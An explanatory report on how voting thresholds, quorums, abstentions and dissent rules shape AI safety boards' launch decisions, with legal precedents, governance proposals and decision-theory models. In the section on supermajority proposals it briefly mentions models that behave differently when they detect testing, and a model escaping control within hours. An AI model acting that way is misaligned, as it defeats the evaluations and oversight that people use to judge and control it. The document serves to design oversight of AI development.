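# Voting Thresholds, Quorums and Dissent Rules for AI Ethics and Safety Boards

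## How voting, quorum and dissent rules work

AI ethics and safety boards advise an AI company on risky decisions, or have the power to delay or stop them. The decision is most often whether to launch a new model. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board loosely, as a collective body meant to promote an organization's ethical behavior, and quite different bodies fit that description. Meta's Oversight Board sits outside the company and works under contract. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of directors. Google DeepMind has had an internal review committee of employees, and Anthropic has a trust that elects members of its board of directors. Most of these bodies are small. The boards listed in the paper have between 7 and 22 members, and Fortune (2025) put the OpenAI committee at four. In a group of that size, one absence can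 change the result of a vote, so the details of the voting rules matter more than they would in a parliament.

### Thresholds, bases and quorums

The voting threshold is the share or number of votes a motion needs to pass. A simple majority is more than half. Robert's Rules of Order's *Frequently asked questions* warn against defining it as "50 percent plus one". If 17 people vote, for example, nine are a majority, but half of 17 plus one is nine and a half. A supermajority is any threshold above a simple majority and below unanimity, such as two thirds or four of five. Under unanimity, one opposing vote defeats the motion.

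A voting rule must specify what its fraction is a fraction of. Legal scholar Adrian Vermeule's *Absolute Voting Rules* (2005) compares a bare "majority" to the incomplete phrase "three multiplied by". The total is usually all seats on the body, the members present, or the votes cast. In the Council of the European Union, a simple majority is 14 of the 27 member states, however many ministers attend (*How does the Council vote?*). On company boards in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a majority of the directors present is enough unless the company's own documents require more (Delaware Code, *§ 141. Board of directors*).

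A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. Delaware law sets the quorum by default at a majority of all board seats, but a company's bylaws can lower it to one third.

The quorum and the voting base together determine how few members can bind the whole board. On a nine-seat board with a quorum of five that decides by a majority of those present, three members can carry a motion if only five attend. With a quorum of three, Delaware's one-third minimum, two members are enough if only three attend. If the rules count only votes cast, and members who abstain still count toward the quorum, a single yes vote carries the motion if the others present abstain.

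When only a quorum attends, raising the threshold to two thirds of those voting adds fewer required votes than requiring a majority of all seats. With five of the nine members present and voting, a simple majority is three votes, two thirds is four, and a majority of all seats is five. Vermeule makes the same point with a body of 100 members and a quorum of 51, where a simple majority of those voting can be as few as 26, two thirds can be as few as 34, and a majority of all members is always 51.

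### The default outcome

The default outcome is what happens to a model if a motion fails, which is that it either launches or waits. This depends on how the rules frame the question. An approval vote must pass before a launch can go ahead, so the model waits if the motion fails. A halt vote is a vote to stop or delay a launch that would otherwise go ahead, so the company launches the model if the motion fails.

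The effect of a high voting threshold depends on whether the board votes to approve a launch or to halt it. For example, a nine-seat board might require six votes to pass a motion, and five members might think a model is not ready while four think it is. In an approval vote, the motion to launch fails with four votes, and the model waits. In a halt vote, the motion to delay fails with five votes, and the model launches even though most of the board wanted to hold it back.

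With a threshold of five and all nine members voting, the framing would have made no difference, because one side must have five votes. Framing matters again on boards with an even number of members. If a four-person committee splits two to two, the motion fails however it is worded, because two votes are not a majority. A tie-break rule settles such cases, usually by giving the chair a deciding vote. Without such a rule, the default outcome stands.

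International trade law offers a real example of a reversed default. Under the old procedure of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, members adopted rulings on trade disputes by consensus, so a single objection could block one. Under its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), a ruling takes effect automatically unless there is a consensus to reject it. A country that wants to block a ruling must now persuade every other member, including the one that just won the dispute. The consensus requirement is as strict as before, but reversing the default has left hardly any country able to block a ruling.

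AI companies' published safety frameworks contain elements of both designs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that its board "may reverse a decision", which describes a power to halt something already decided. Naver, a South Korean internet company, leaves final decisions to its board or the board's risk committee, which is closer to an approval vote. Neither wording specifies how many votes are required.

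### Who can block

On a board with *n* seats where a motion needs *q* votes, a motion fails once so many members oppose it that fewer than *q* remain. If *k* members are opposed, at most *n* − *k* can vote in favor, and *n* − *k* is less than *q* as soon as *k* reaches *n* − *q* + 1. That number is the blocking minority, the smallest group whose opposition defeats a motion. (Under a simple majority it is not always a minority, but the name has stuck.) For nine seats, with everyone voting, the figures are these:

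| Threshold | Votes to pass | Votes to block | Members needed to stop a launch in an approval vote | Members needed to stop a launch in a halt vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Two thirds | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Unanimity | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The number of votes needed to pass a motion and the number needed to block it always add up to *n* + 1, which is ten here. Raising the threshold by one vote therefore lowers the number needed to block by one, so no threshold makes both passing and blocking difficult.

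If all nine members vote, four worried members can stop the launch whether the rule requires six votes to approve it or four to halt it. The halt rule is unusual in that fewer than half the members can take action. *Submajority Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) collects precedents for such rules, including the clause of the US Constitution that lets one fifth of the members present in either house of Congress force a roll-call vote.

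The two rules are no longer equivalent when a member is absent. Suppose five members favor a launch and four are worried, but one of the four is ill on the day of the vote. An approval vote gets five of the six votes it needs, so the model waits, whereas a halt vote gets three of the four it needs, so the model launches. A board that wants absences to favor caution should therefore prefer an approval vote.

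Quorum rules can also let a minority block decisions. If a nine-seat board needs seven members present, any three can prevent a decision by staying away. They can also walk out partway through, because under Robert's Rules of Order a meeting that has lost its quorum may not transact substantive business. In *The Federalist 58* (1788), one of the essays written to defend the proposed US Constitution, James Madison opposed requiring more than a majority for a quorum, partly because it would encourage walkouts, which he called "the baneful practice of secessions". He granted that a higher quorum might hinder hasty measures, but thought the disadvantages outweighed that benefit.

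### Empty seats, abstentions and recusals

Boards seldom vote at full strength. Seats fall vacant, members miss meetings, and some members attend but abstain, or decline to vote. Others recuse themselves, withdrawing from a decision because of a conflict of interest. When the researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's committee in 2026 while holding a post as a US government adviser on AI, the OpenAI Foundation stated that he would recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI in his government role. Boards need a specific rule on recusal because, under Robert's Rules, a member with a personal financial interest should not vote, but nobody can compel that member to refrain.

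How these gaps affect a motion depends on the base:

| What happens | Base: all seats | Base: members present | Base: votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seat is vacant, or a member is absent | Works as a vote against the motion | Drops out of the count | Drops out of the count |
| A member attends but abstains | Works as a vote against the motion | Works as a vote against the motion | Drops out of the count |
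| A member recuses and leaves the room | Works as a vote against the motion | Drops out of the count | Drops out of the count |

Suppose a nine-seat board has two vacancies, one member recuses and leaves, one abstains, and the other five split three to two in favor of a motion. The motion passes if the rule requires a majority of votes cast. It fails if the rule requires a majority of the six members present, which is four votes, or a majority of all seats, which is five. If one opponent switches sides, the motion passes among members present but still fails over all seats, because the vacancies, recusal and abstention leave only five voters and all of them must agree.

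Vermeule describes *Lewis v. University of Pittsburgh*, a case in a US appeals court with ten judges, eight of whom were available to vote on whether the full court should rehear it. Five voted yes, but the request failed because the rule required a majority of all ten judges. Some other appeals courts avoid this problem by leaving disqualified judges out of the total when they calculate a majority. Similarly, when a director has a personal interest in a deal, Delaware law lets a majority of the disinterested directors then serving authorize it, even if the disinterested directors are fewer than a quorum.

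When the threshold is a share of all seats, abstaining has the same effect as voting no. An abstention therefore helps to block a launch if the motion is to approve it, but helps the launch go ahead if the motion is to halt it. In either case, the member doesn't have to take a side publicly. Vermeule calls this "strategic ambiguity" and quotes Jeremy Bentham's complaint that an absent legislator betrays his duty while keeping his reputation. Vermeule is more forgiving, because ambiguity can also protect a member from people who would punish an honest vote. On an AI board, those people might be the executives who decide whether to reappoint the member, though an abstention that quietly lets a launch through is hard to defend on that ground.

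Some bodies specify how abstentions count under each voting rule. Under the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* procedure, its form of supermajority, an abstention counts as a vote against. When the Council must act unanimously, an abstention does not prevent a decision, so a government can let a measure through without endorsing it.

Vacancies can also prevent a quorum, depending on whether the quorum is based on all seats or only on filled ones. A Delaware board's quorum is based on all its seats, so if only four of nine directors remain, they cannot reach the required five, and the board can take no valid decision at a meeting until it fills a seat. A board committee's quorum is based only on the directors then serving on it, so a nine-seat committee with four members left needs three to attend, and two of those can decide. The stricter board rule can stop a sole remaining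 director from acting for his own benefit. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley*, the last director on a three-seat board had issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary of $150,000. The court held that one director out of three was not a quorum and that he could not validly do either.

### What happens to the losing side

Recorded dissent is a member's opposition entered in the minutes or in the published decision. A minority report also gives the dissenters' reasons. Neither changes the result of the vote, but both can inform people who can act later, such as a regulator or a full board of directors reviewing a committee's decision.

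Ordinary minutes do not preserve the reasons for dissent. Under Robert's Rules, minutes record what a meeting did, and it is improper to summarize what members said. A board that follows the manual would therefore record that a launch was approved and leave out the arguments against it. When the Council of the European Union adopts laws, it publishes how each member state voted, along with any explanations and statements. An AI board that wants to preserve its dissents needs a rule that requires them to be recorded and specifies who may read them.

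### Deadlock, capture and speed

Every one of these rules affects whether a board can decide, who controls the decision, and how long it takes.

A board is deadlocked when no motion can pass, so the default outcome prevails. Schuett and colleagues warn that too high a majority or quorum "could bias the board towards inaction". For a launch, the effect of that bias depends on the default, since inaction by the board can mean that the company releases the model on schedule.

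A faction can capture a board, meaning control its decisions, by passing motions or by blocking them. Low quorums make it easier to pass motions, because the faction can wait for a day when its opponents are away. Vermeule gives the example of a measure that passes 26 to 25 in a half-empty chamber but would have lost 74 to 26 in a full one. High thresholds make it easier to block motions. In *The Federalist 22* (1787), Alexander Hamilton imagined a country that needs to make peace while its ally wants the war to continue. The ally would have to bribe fewer people to prevent peace if peace required two thirds of the votes than if it required a simple majority.

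Hamilton's arithmetic also applies to a board's vote on releasing a model. On a nine-seat board with a two-thirds rule, executives who want a release need six friendly members if the board votes on approving it, but only four if the board votes on halting it. A faction determined to stop every release needs four members in an approval vote and six in a halt vote. Hamilton's broader case against supermajorities applies less well. He was arguing for a stronger national government and assumed that in an emergency "there is commonly a necessity for action". Whether that is true for a board depends on what happens if it doesn't act. His argument is a serious objection to a high threshold for halting a dangerous model. It has much less force against a high threshold for approving a model, unless the delay itself does harm, for instance by holding back a security fix.

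Speed is how quickly the board reaches a valid decision after receiving a question. Delaware directors can attend by telephone, but they can act without a meeting only if every one of them consents in writing or electronically, so one director who withholds consent can force a meeting. Schuett and colleagues add that a board that cannot call its own urgent meetings will not respond adequately to emergencies. Delay also favors the default outcome: a slow board holds up a launch that needs its approval, but if the board must vote to halt a launch, the launch may happen before it decides.

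Few AI boards have held this kind of power for long. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three of the twelve companies it assessed. The AI bodies' own charters and disputes are the most direct evidence, but there are few of them, so most of the evidence comes from other sources. Researchers have made recommendations for AI boards, largely by argument and analogy. Mathematical models show how a rule would work if members had certain information and motives, and laboratory experiments test whether people behave that way, usually for small stakes. Company boards, courts and expert committees have used these rules for decisions with real consequences, but under pressures that only partly resemble those an AI board faces before a launch.

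## What researchers have recommended for AI boards

Few people have published advice on how an AI board should vote. The fullest treatment is still the 2023 paper by Schuett and colleagues, published in a journal in 2024. It lists the options for a company setting up an ethics board and comments on some of them. Later proposals include voting thresholds, but mostly for government projects or companies that buy AI tools.

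None of this advice comes from comparing the results of boards with different rules, and such a comparison would be hard to make. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) is based on interviews with people about their organizations' internal review of algorithms. Five said their committees could make go/no-go decisions, but nearly all the interviewees found it hard to define success for such a body.

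### The options for a voting procedure

Schuett and colleagues expect virtually all ethics boards to decide by voting. A board could require a simple majority, a supermajority or unanimity, or it could accept a plurality, where the option with the most votes wins even with less than half of them. This matters when a board has three choices, such as releasing a model, releasing it to a few testers, or waiting. If nine members split four, three and two, the model gets a full release, although five members wanted something more cautious.

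The paper suggests a majority of members as a natural quorum, which is six on a ten-member board. It also allows different quorums for different decisions, so a board could require more members to attend for a launch decision than for routine business.

Not every member needs a vote on every question. A board could let only the relevant subcommittee vote on a subject, or give outside experts a temporary vote. Both arrangements bring in expertise, but they also give power to whoever chooses the subcommittee or the experts.

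Members may want to abstain because they feel poorly informed or mildly disapprove of a motion without wanting to oppose it. The board can allow abstention always, never, or only for some decisions, but a member with a conflict of interest must abstain. The board could also allow proxy voting, in which an absent member asks someone else to vote for them. It could limit this to cases of illness or to less consequential decisions, which presumably would not include a major launch.

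An AI board could meet on a fixed schedule, whenever it chooses, when the company asks, or whenever an event on an agreed list occurs, such as an upcoming deployment. A fixed schedule alone would be too slow for many launches, because a company could train, test and release a model between meetings held months apart. Google's short-lived external advisory council planned four meetings a year, and the ethics board of Axon, which makes police technology, had two official meetings a year.

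Schuett and colleagues give firmer advice on removing a member. They say removal should require both a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and that a member's substantive decisions should never count as a reason. On a nine-seat board, a two-thirds threshold would stop a faction of five from expelling its opponents, but a faction of six could still expel them unless the rules also required a reason.

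The paper also suggests that a contract could let the company's directors override the ethics board if they reach "the same voting majority". That phrase could mean the same rule or the same margin. Suppose an ethics board has ten members, decides by simple majority, and votes nine to one to halt a launch. If the company has nine directors, five could override the halt under the same rule, but all nine would have to agree to match the 90 percent margin. The second reading would make the halt much harder to override, but it would also pressure the lone dissenter to keep quiet, because unanimous decisions would be the hardest to reverse.

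Schuett and colleagues don't name a voting threshold for launches. They think the right design depends so heavily on context that it is very difficult to make recommendations in the abstract.

### When inaction is dangerous

Schuett and colleagues warn that a high majority or quorum requirement favors inaction. This matters most when a board votes on whether to halt a launch, because the model launches if the motion fails. When a launch needs the board's approval, a failed motion blocks it, and the designers may have wanted that caution.

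William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that where a failure would be unrecoverable, the downsides of acting are more worrying than those of not acting. The evaluation organization METR drafted a similar rule, without endorsing it as a recommendation, in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Under that rule, a release proceeds only when the company deems the risk acceptable. If a board made that judgment by vote, a failed motion would leave the model unreleased.

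Even a board with a cautious default sometimes has to act. It may need to commission an outside test, tighten a reporting rule or withdraw a model already in use. Requiring a high threshold for every decision would obstruct those measures too, which is a good reason to vary the threshold by type of decision, as the more detailed recent proposals do.

### Proposals that name a threshold

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) imagines that the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. A board of technical experts would have legal authority over the project's riskiest steps. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a similar project run by a coalition of democracies. Its author calls it work in progress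 and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics".

Two templates for ordinary companies, AI Council Toolkit's *Foundation Pack* and NIRS's *AI Governance Charter Template* (2023), give voting rules for the smaller question of whether staff may use a particular AI tool.

| Proposal | Who votes | Ordinary decisions | More serious decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Technical experts on a government board | Simple majority | Supermajority of unspecified size |
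| Forethought | Countries, weighted by investment | Simple majority | Two thirds of votes, plus two thirds of founding members |
| AI Council Toolkit | A company's AI council | Consensus, or a simple majority if that fails | Referral to an executive |
| NIRS | A company's AI committee | The IT manager decides alone | Majority vote on tools above a cost limit |

The company templates are weak guides to a launch because they cover buying tools, and a company can usually stop using a tool it regrets buying. They are also incomplete. For example, AI Council Toolkit's *AI Council Charter*, a companion form, leaves the quorum blank for the company to define.

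Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that corporate law should require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. In Delaware, unless the new law or the company's documents set other rules, two members of a three-director committee would be a quorum and could decide together.

### Simple majority

The main argument for a simple majority is speed, which Forethought gives as one reason for using it in most decisions. But the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes in Forethought's scheme, so it could make those decisions alone. A board whose members have equal votes would save much less time, since more than half of them would still have to agree.

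Hastings-Woodhouse reserves simple majorities for reversible, lower-risk decisions, such as approving a new testing method. A board can correct a mistake in such a decision at a later meeting. Some launches are partly reversible too, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, even though it cannot undo harm already done. It cannot recall a model that others have downloaded. Forethought lists both deployment and the release of a model's weights (the files needed to run it) among the major decisions that need more than a simple majority.

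Neither proposal defends a simple majority for approving a dangerous launch. A simple majority is easier to justify for a halt vote because, as the warning about inaction from Schuett and colleagues implies, a board that must act to prevent harm needs a threshold it can reach.

### Supermajority

Hastings-Woodhouse makes the most developed case for a supermajority. The project would have to stop at a series of checkpoints, such as before and after the main training run, before staff start using the model, and before the model gets access to further systems or computing power. At each checkpoint the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe in a particular setting. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

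The reasons for this caution are that safety tests are unreliable, a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, and fear of falling behind a rival may tempt the project to accept too much risk. These are good reasons to require more than a narrow majority for approval, but they don't show how large the majority should be, and the proposal gives no figure.

A small board has few voting thresholds to choose from. One model that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends is the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, with no more than three from one political party. On a board of five, the smallest supermajority is four, so any two members could block a checkpoint. Because of the party limit, no party could pass a checkpoint without at least one outside vote.

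Forethought wants a supermajority mainly to prevent capture. With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could block any motion that needed two thirds. To pass one, it would need votes from other members and the agreement of six of the nine founding members, including itself. Any four founders could therefore block a deployment. An AI company could adapt the idea by requiring a separate majority among the board members it does not employ.

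Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* cites the legal scholars Posner and Sykes, who argue that requiring a larger majority makes decisions harder to reach but also makes it harder to exploit the minority.

A board could demand stronger evidence instead of more votes. Saunders suggests that the expected benefits of a risky decision should outweigh its downsides by a wide margin, perhaps tenfold, to allow for errors in the calculation. A board could combine that standard with any voting threshold, though its members would still have to judge whether a launch met the standard.

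### Unanimity

Nobody seems to have published a defense of requiring unanimity before an AI company can launch a model. The nearest argument concerns countries that jointly control the rules built into AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares letting any one of several approving countries block a rule change with letting a majority or supermajority decide. If a majority or supermajority decided, countries could collude against a rival that lacked the votes to block them, for example by slowing down a type of chip or AI model that mainly the rival uses. Major countries would therefore want a veto. The paper also gives the opposing argument that letting a supermajority overrule one country could help prevent a concentration of power.

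This argument for unanimity doesn't apply well to a safety board. A country uses its veto to protect itself, whereas a board member is supposed to judge risks to other people and usually loses nothing when outvoted. The argument would apply better to a member who represented a group that a launch might harm. Unanimity would also let one mistaken or captured member hold up every launch, which would give the company a strong reason to appoint people who never object.

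### A halt by one person

Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff order an immediate halt to a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent risk. A designated colleague would carry out the order. Whoever gave it might then have to justify it to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior government official a few hours later. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision.

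The argument is that the people working directly with a model are likely to notice a danger first, while the organization's incentives favor those who worry less. Toyota lets any production worker pull a cord to stop the line, and airlines train junior crew members to challenge their superiors. These precedents show that organizations can function when staff have this kind of power. But a false alarm about what a model might do is harder to recognize than one in a factory.

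Someone could use the halt to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers allowing staff only to request a pause, which another team would quickly review, but notes that even a short review might take too long if a model escaped control within hours. Requiring senior approval for pauses of more than an hour would limit the damage from a malicious halt.

The proposal also suggests requiring a supermajority of the board to resume training, which creates a harder problem. If a five-member board voted three to two to resume, the motion would fall one vote short, but a motion to extend the pause would fail too. The pause would presumably continue, because the technical team must present a safety case before training resumes. One employee and two board members could then stop the project for a long time. The rules should either state that the pause continues after such a split or set a date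 when it expires, depending on which outcome the designers want.

Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the project's data centers. The switches are meant more to stop the United States from seizing control than to act on judgments about a model's safety. Neither proposal lets a small group of board members, such as three out of nine, order a halt together, an arrangement that would be harder for one saboteur to abuse.

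### Recording and protecting dissent

There is even less advice on dissent. AI Council Toolkit has the chair first ask whether anyone objects, then call a vote if there is no consensus, and record dissenting views in the minutes. NRC Health's *AI task force charter template* (2024), written for health-care organizations, asks for a documented way to escalate unresolved conflicts but leaves each organization to design it.

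Hastings-Woodhouse wants a process that resolves disagreements as well as recording them. It would be based on a procedure at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. Dissenters in the AI project could stay anonymous by having someone else represent them, and could appeal the panel's decision. The proposal is for technical staff, but a company could offer the same review to an outvoted board member.

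Anonymity matters because dissenters may fear for their jobs. Saunders objected that OpenAI's chief executive could overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group about whether a model was safe enough to deploy. The company could also have fired a dissenting member of the group and then pressed them to sign an agreement not to discuss the dispute with the public or the government. OpenAI has since taken steps to undo those agreements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that, in most cases, chief executives of AI providers still had substantial discretion over whether to proceed. In those cases, a dissent recorded in the minutes may reach only the chief executive who overruled it.

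None of these proposals would require an AI board to publish its dissents. But Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board without legal power could publish its decisions, in the hope that public outcry would push the company to follow them.

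## What mathematical models predict

Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority before a risky step but doesn't say how large it should be. Economists and political scientists have built models of committees that can be used to calculate a threshold, provided someone can estimate how often the members are right and how much harm their mistakes would do. The simplest models treat each vote as an honest but fallible judgment. Later ones allow for members who vote tactically, or who have different goals and bargain.

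### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the founding result in 1785. It assumes that a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and that each member has the same probability of choosing correctly. It also assumes that the members' choices are independent, so one member's mistake does not make another's more likely. If each member's probability of being right is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group than in a smaller one (with odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If the probability is below one half, larger groups do worse.

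When each member is right 70 percent of the time, a majority is right 78.4 percent of the time on a board of three, 83.7 percent on a board of five and 90.1 percent on a board of nine. On a board of five whose members are each right only 40 percent of the time, a majority is right 31.7 percent of the time.

Boards with the same average skill can differ in how often the majority is right. *More, better or different?* (2024), a review of jury theorems, gives an example with three members who are right 70 percent of the time on average. If all three are equally skilled, the majority is sometimes wrong. If two are always right and the third is right only 10 percent of the time, the majority is never wrong, because the first two form a majority on their own.

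In Condorcet's theorem, all mistakes count equally. But a board reviewing a launch can err by releasing an unsafe model or by holding back a safe one, and few people would consider these mistakes equally bad.

### How the cost of mistakes sets the threshold

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, modeled a committee in which every member evaluates every project, and a project goes ahead if at least *k* members approve. Good projects earn money and bad ones lose it. Raising *k* stops more bad projects but also more good ones. The best *k* depends on how common bad projects are, what each kind of mistake costs, and how often members make it.

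Suppose a five-member board reviews proposed launches, 20 percent of which are unsafe. Each member independently judges correctly 70 percent of the time, whether the model is safe or unsafe, and votes accordingly. Holding back a safe model counts as a loss of one unit. The last three columns give the board's total losses over 100 proposed launches if each unsafe launch counts as a loss of 3, 20 or 100 units.

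| Votes needed to approve | Equivalent number of votes to halt | Unsafe launches that go ahead | Safe launches that go ahead | Loss at 3 | Loss at 20 | Loss at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 47.2% | 96.9% | 31 | 191 | 946 |
| 3 | 3 | 16.3% | 83.7% | 23 | 78 | 339 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.1% | 52.8% | 40 | 50 | 99 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2% | 16.8% | 67 | 68 | 71 |

If an unsafe launch is three times as bad as a needless delay, a five-member board does best to require three votes to approve a launch. It should require four votes if an unsafe launch is 20 times as bad, and all five if it is 100 times as bad.

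Before anyone votes, the odds are 4 to 1 that the model is safe. Each approval multiplies those odds by 7/3, the ratio of a member's chance of being right to the chance of being wrong, and each vote against divides them by the same amount. The odds of safety are therefore about 9 to 1 after a 3–2 vote in favor, 51 to 1 after a 4–1 vote, and 277 to 1 after a 5–0 vote. A launch is worthwhile if the odds exceed the cost ratio, so three approvals are enough up to a ratio of about 9, four up to about 51, and five up to about 277. Above that, the board should refuse to launch even if all five members approve, because their judgment isn't reliable enough for the stakes.

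Suppose instead that the board votes on whether to halt a launch. If a halt needs three votes, the results are the same as when approval needs three. If it needs four, 47.2 percent of unsafe launches go ahead. A four-vote halt rule is therefore less cautious than a company might think, and it is the best rule only if an unsafe launch does less than about 1.7 times as much harm as a needless delay. To match an approval rule of four votes, the board would have to let any two members order a halt.

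These results also depend on which mistakes members tend to make. Suppose the five members approve 90 percent of safe models but 50 percent of unsafe ones. Their average accuracy is still 70 percent, but they lean toward approval. The best threshold then rises to four votes at a cost ratio of 3 and to five at a ratio of 20. At a ratio of 100, even a unanimous vote does not justify a launch. A company that fills its board with people inclined to approve would need a higher threshold to get the same protection.

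### Board size, quorum and expertise

Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, derived a formula for the best threshold. For members of equal skill, and with the terms adapted to a launch, the share of votes needed to approve is

½ × [1 + (ln *R* + ln *O*) / (*n* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)))]

where *R* is the cost ratio, *O* the odds that a launch is unsafe before anyone votes, *n* the number of voters and *p* each member's chance of being right. In the five-member example with a cost ratio of 20, *O* is 0.25 and the formula gives 69 percent of the votes. That is 3.45 votes, so the board needs four.

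Multiplying out the formula shows that the decision depends on the margin, the number of approvals minus the number of votes against. At a cost ratio of 20, the margin must be at least 1.9 votes, whatever the size of the board. A board of five reaches that with a 4–1 vote and a board of nine with 6–3. As Sah and Stiglitz also found, when both kinds of mistake are equally likely, the best threshold rises by one vote for every two members added, so a larger board needs a share of votes closer to a simple majority.

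A threshold set as a share of votes cast can be met with too small a margin when few members attend. On a full board of nine, two thirds means at least 6–3, which is a large enough margin. If only three members attend, two thirds means 2–1, and the odds of safety after that vote are only 9 to 1. The board could fix this by requiring a margin of at least two votes, or by setting a quorum high enough that two thirds of those voting always gives that margin.

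If members differ in skill, the best rule gives them different weights. Nitzan and Paroush showed that each member's weight should be proportional to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the member's probability of being right. A member who is right 90 percent of the time should count about 2.6 times as much as one who is right 70 percent of the time, so three of the weaker members could outvote the stronger one, but two could not. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) generalized the result. This general version covers members who are better at recognizing one kind of project than the other, as Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002) explain in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* They add that equal votes can be more practical because the people writing the rules often don't know who will sit on the committee.

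How board members review a launch also affects speed. Sah and Stiglitz compare a committee whose members all evaluate a project at once with a hierarchy that passes it up level by level. A five-level hierarchy accepts the same projects as a committee of five that requires unanimity. The hierarchy needs fewer evaluations, because the first rejection ends the process, but it takes longer to accept a project. A company that wants to launch quickly would do better to have board members review the launch in parallel than one after another.

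### When members share the same evidence

All of these calculations hold only if members make their mistakes independently. But an AI board's members would probably read the same test results, prepared by the same company staff, so a test that missed a danger would mislead all of them.

Suppose that for half of all launches, the five members all vote according to a single report that is right 70 percent of the time, and for the other half they judge independently, as before. Under unanimity, the board now approves 15.1 percent of unsafe launches instead of 0.2 percent. With a threshold of four votes, it approves 16.5 percent instead of 3.1 percent, and with a threshold of three, 23.2 percent instead of 16.3 percent. Raising the threshold from three votes to five therefore prevents only about a third of the unsafe launches that the board would otherwise approve, compared with nearly all of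 them if members always judged independently.

Shared evidence also makes a 5–0 vote weaker evidence of safety than a 4–1 vote. After a 4–1 vote, the odds of safety are still 51 to 1, because the disagreement shows that the members judged separately. After a 5–0 vote, they are only about 11 to 1, because the members may all have trusted the same faulty report. At a cost ratio of 20, every threshold then leads to greater losses than refusing all launches, so the company would need better evidence rather than a different voting rule.

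Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found that the same reversal can occur in a more general model, where members' errors are more closely correlated for bad proposals than for good ones. They also calculated that, as a committee grows, the error rate of a majority approaches Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*), where *p* is each member's accuracy, *ρ* is the correlation between members' underlying judgments, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If *p* is 0.7 and *ρ* is 0.6, the limit is about 25 percent, compared with 30 percent for a single member. If *ρ* falls to 0.3, the limit falls to about 17 percent. So a board whose members all read the same report gains little from adding members, and would probably gain more from a second test by someone else.

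To measure such correlations, Li and Hai had 28 language models cast 174,384 votes on whether to accept factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. For openly available models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6. Asking the same model three times and taking the majority barely helped. On held-out questions, Li and Hai then compared ways of choosing a threshold. Simple majority had an average loss of 60.3 on their scale. Choosing the threshold according to how serious the mistakes would be, while assuming independence, reduced the loss to 52.5, and allowing for correlation reduced it to 50.8.

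Most of the improvement came from adjusting the threshold to how serious each kind of error would be. This is encouraging, because the seriousness of errors is easier to discuss in advance than the correlation between voters' mistakes. But the voters were AI models, so the results apply most directly to a company that uses several models to review a launch. People with different training might share fewer mistakes, or they might share more after hearing the same presentation.

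### Why a member might vote against their own evidence

So far every member has voted honestly. But even members who all want the same outcome can have a reason not to.

Suppose the same five-member board, with independent evidence and a cost ratio of 20, must approve a launch unanimously. One member's evidence suggests that the model is unsafe. Her vote changes the result only if the other four approve, so she should vote as if they do. If they are voting honestly, four pieces of evidence then point to safety and only hers points to danger. The odds of safety are 51 to 1, well above the cost ratio, so she votes to approve despite her own evidence.

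If every member always acted on this reasoning, approvals would carry no information, and a worried member would have no reason to defer to them. In equilibrium, where no member can do better by changing strategy alone, members with worrying evidence instead approve about 15 percent of the time in this example. As a result, 1.1 percent of unsafe launches and 22.8 percent of safe ones go ahead, compared with 0.2 and 16.8 percent under honest voting.

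Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) developed this argument for criminal juries and concluded that unanimity performs worse than other rules, especially in large groups. In the example, if the board grows from five members to nine and still requires unanimity, it approves 1.2 percent of unsafe launches and 19.6 percent of safe ones, so both kinds of mistake become more common. If the board instead goes from requiring four of five votes to requiring six of nine, approvals fall from 3.1 to 2.5 percent for unsafe launches and rise from 52.8 to 73.0 percent for safe ones. Members vote honestly under both of those rules. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested the theory in the laboratory and found that many people do vote against their own evidence under unanimity.

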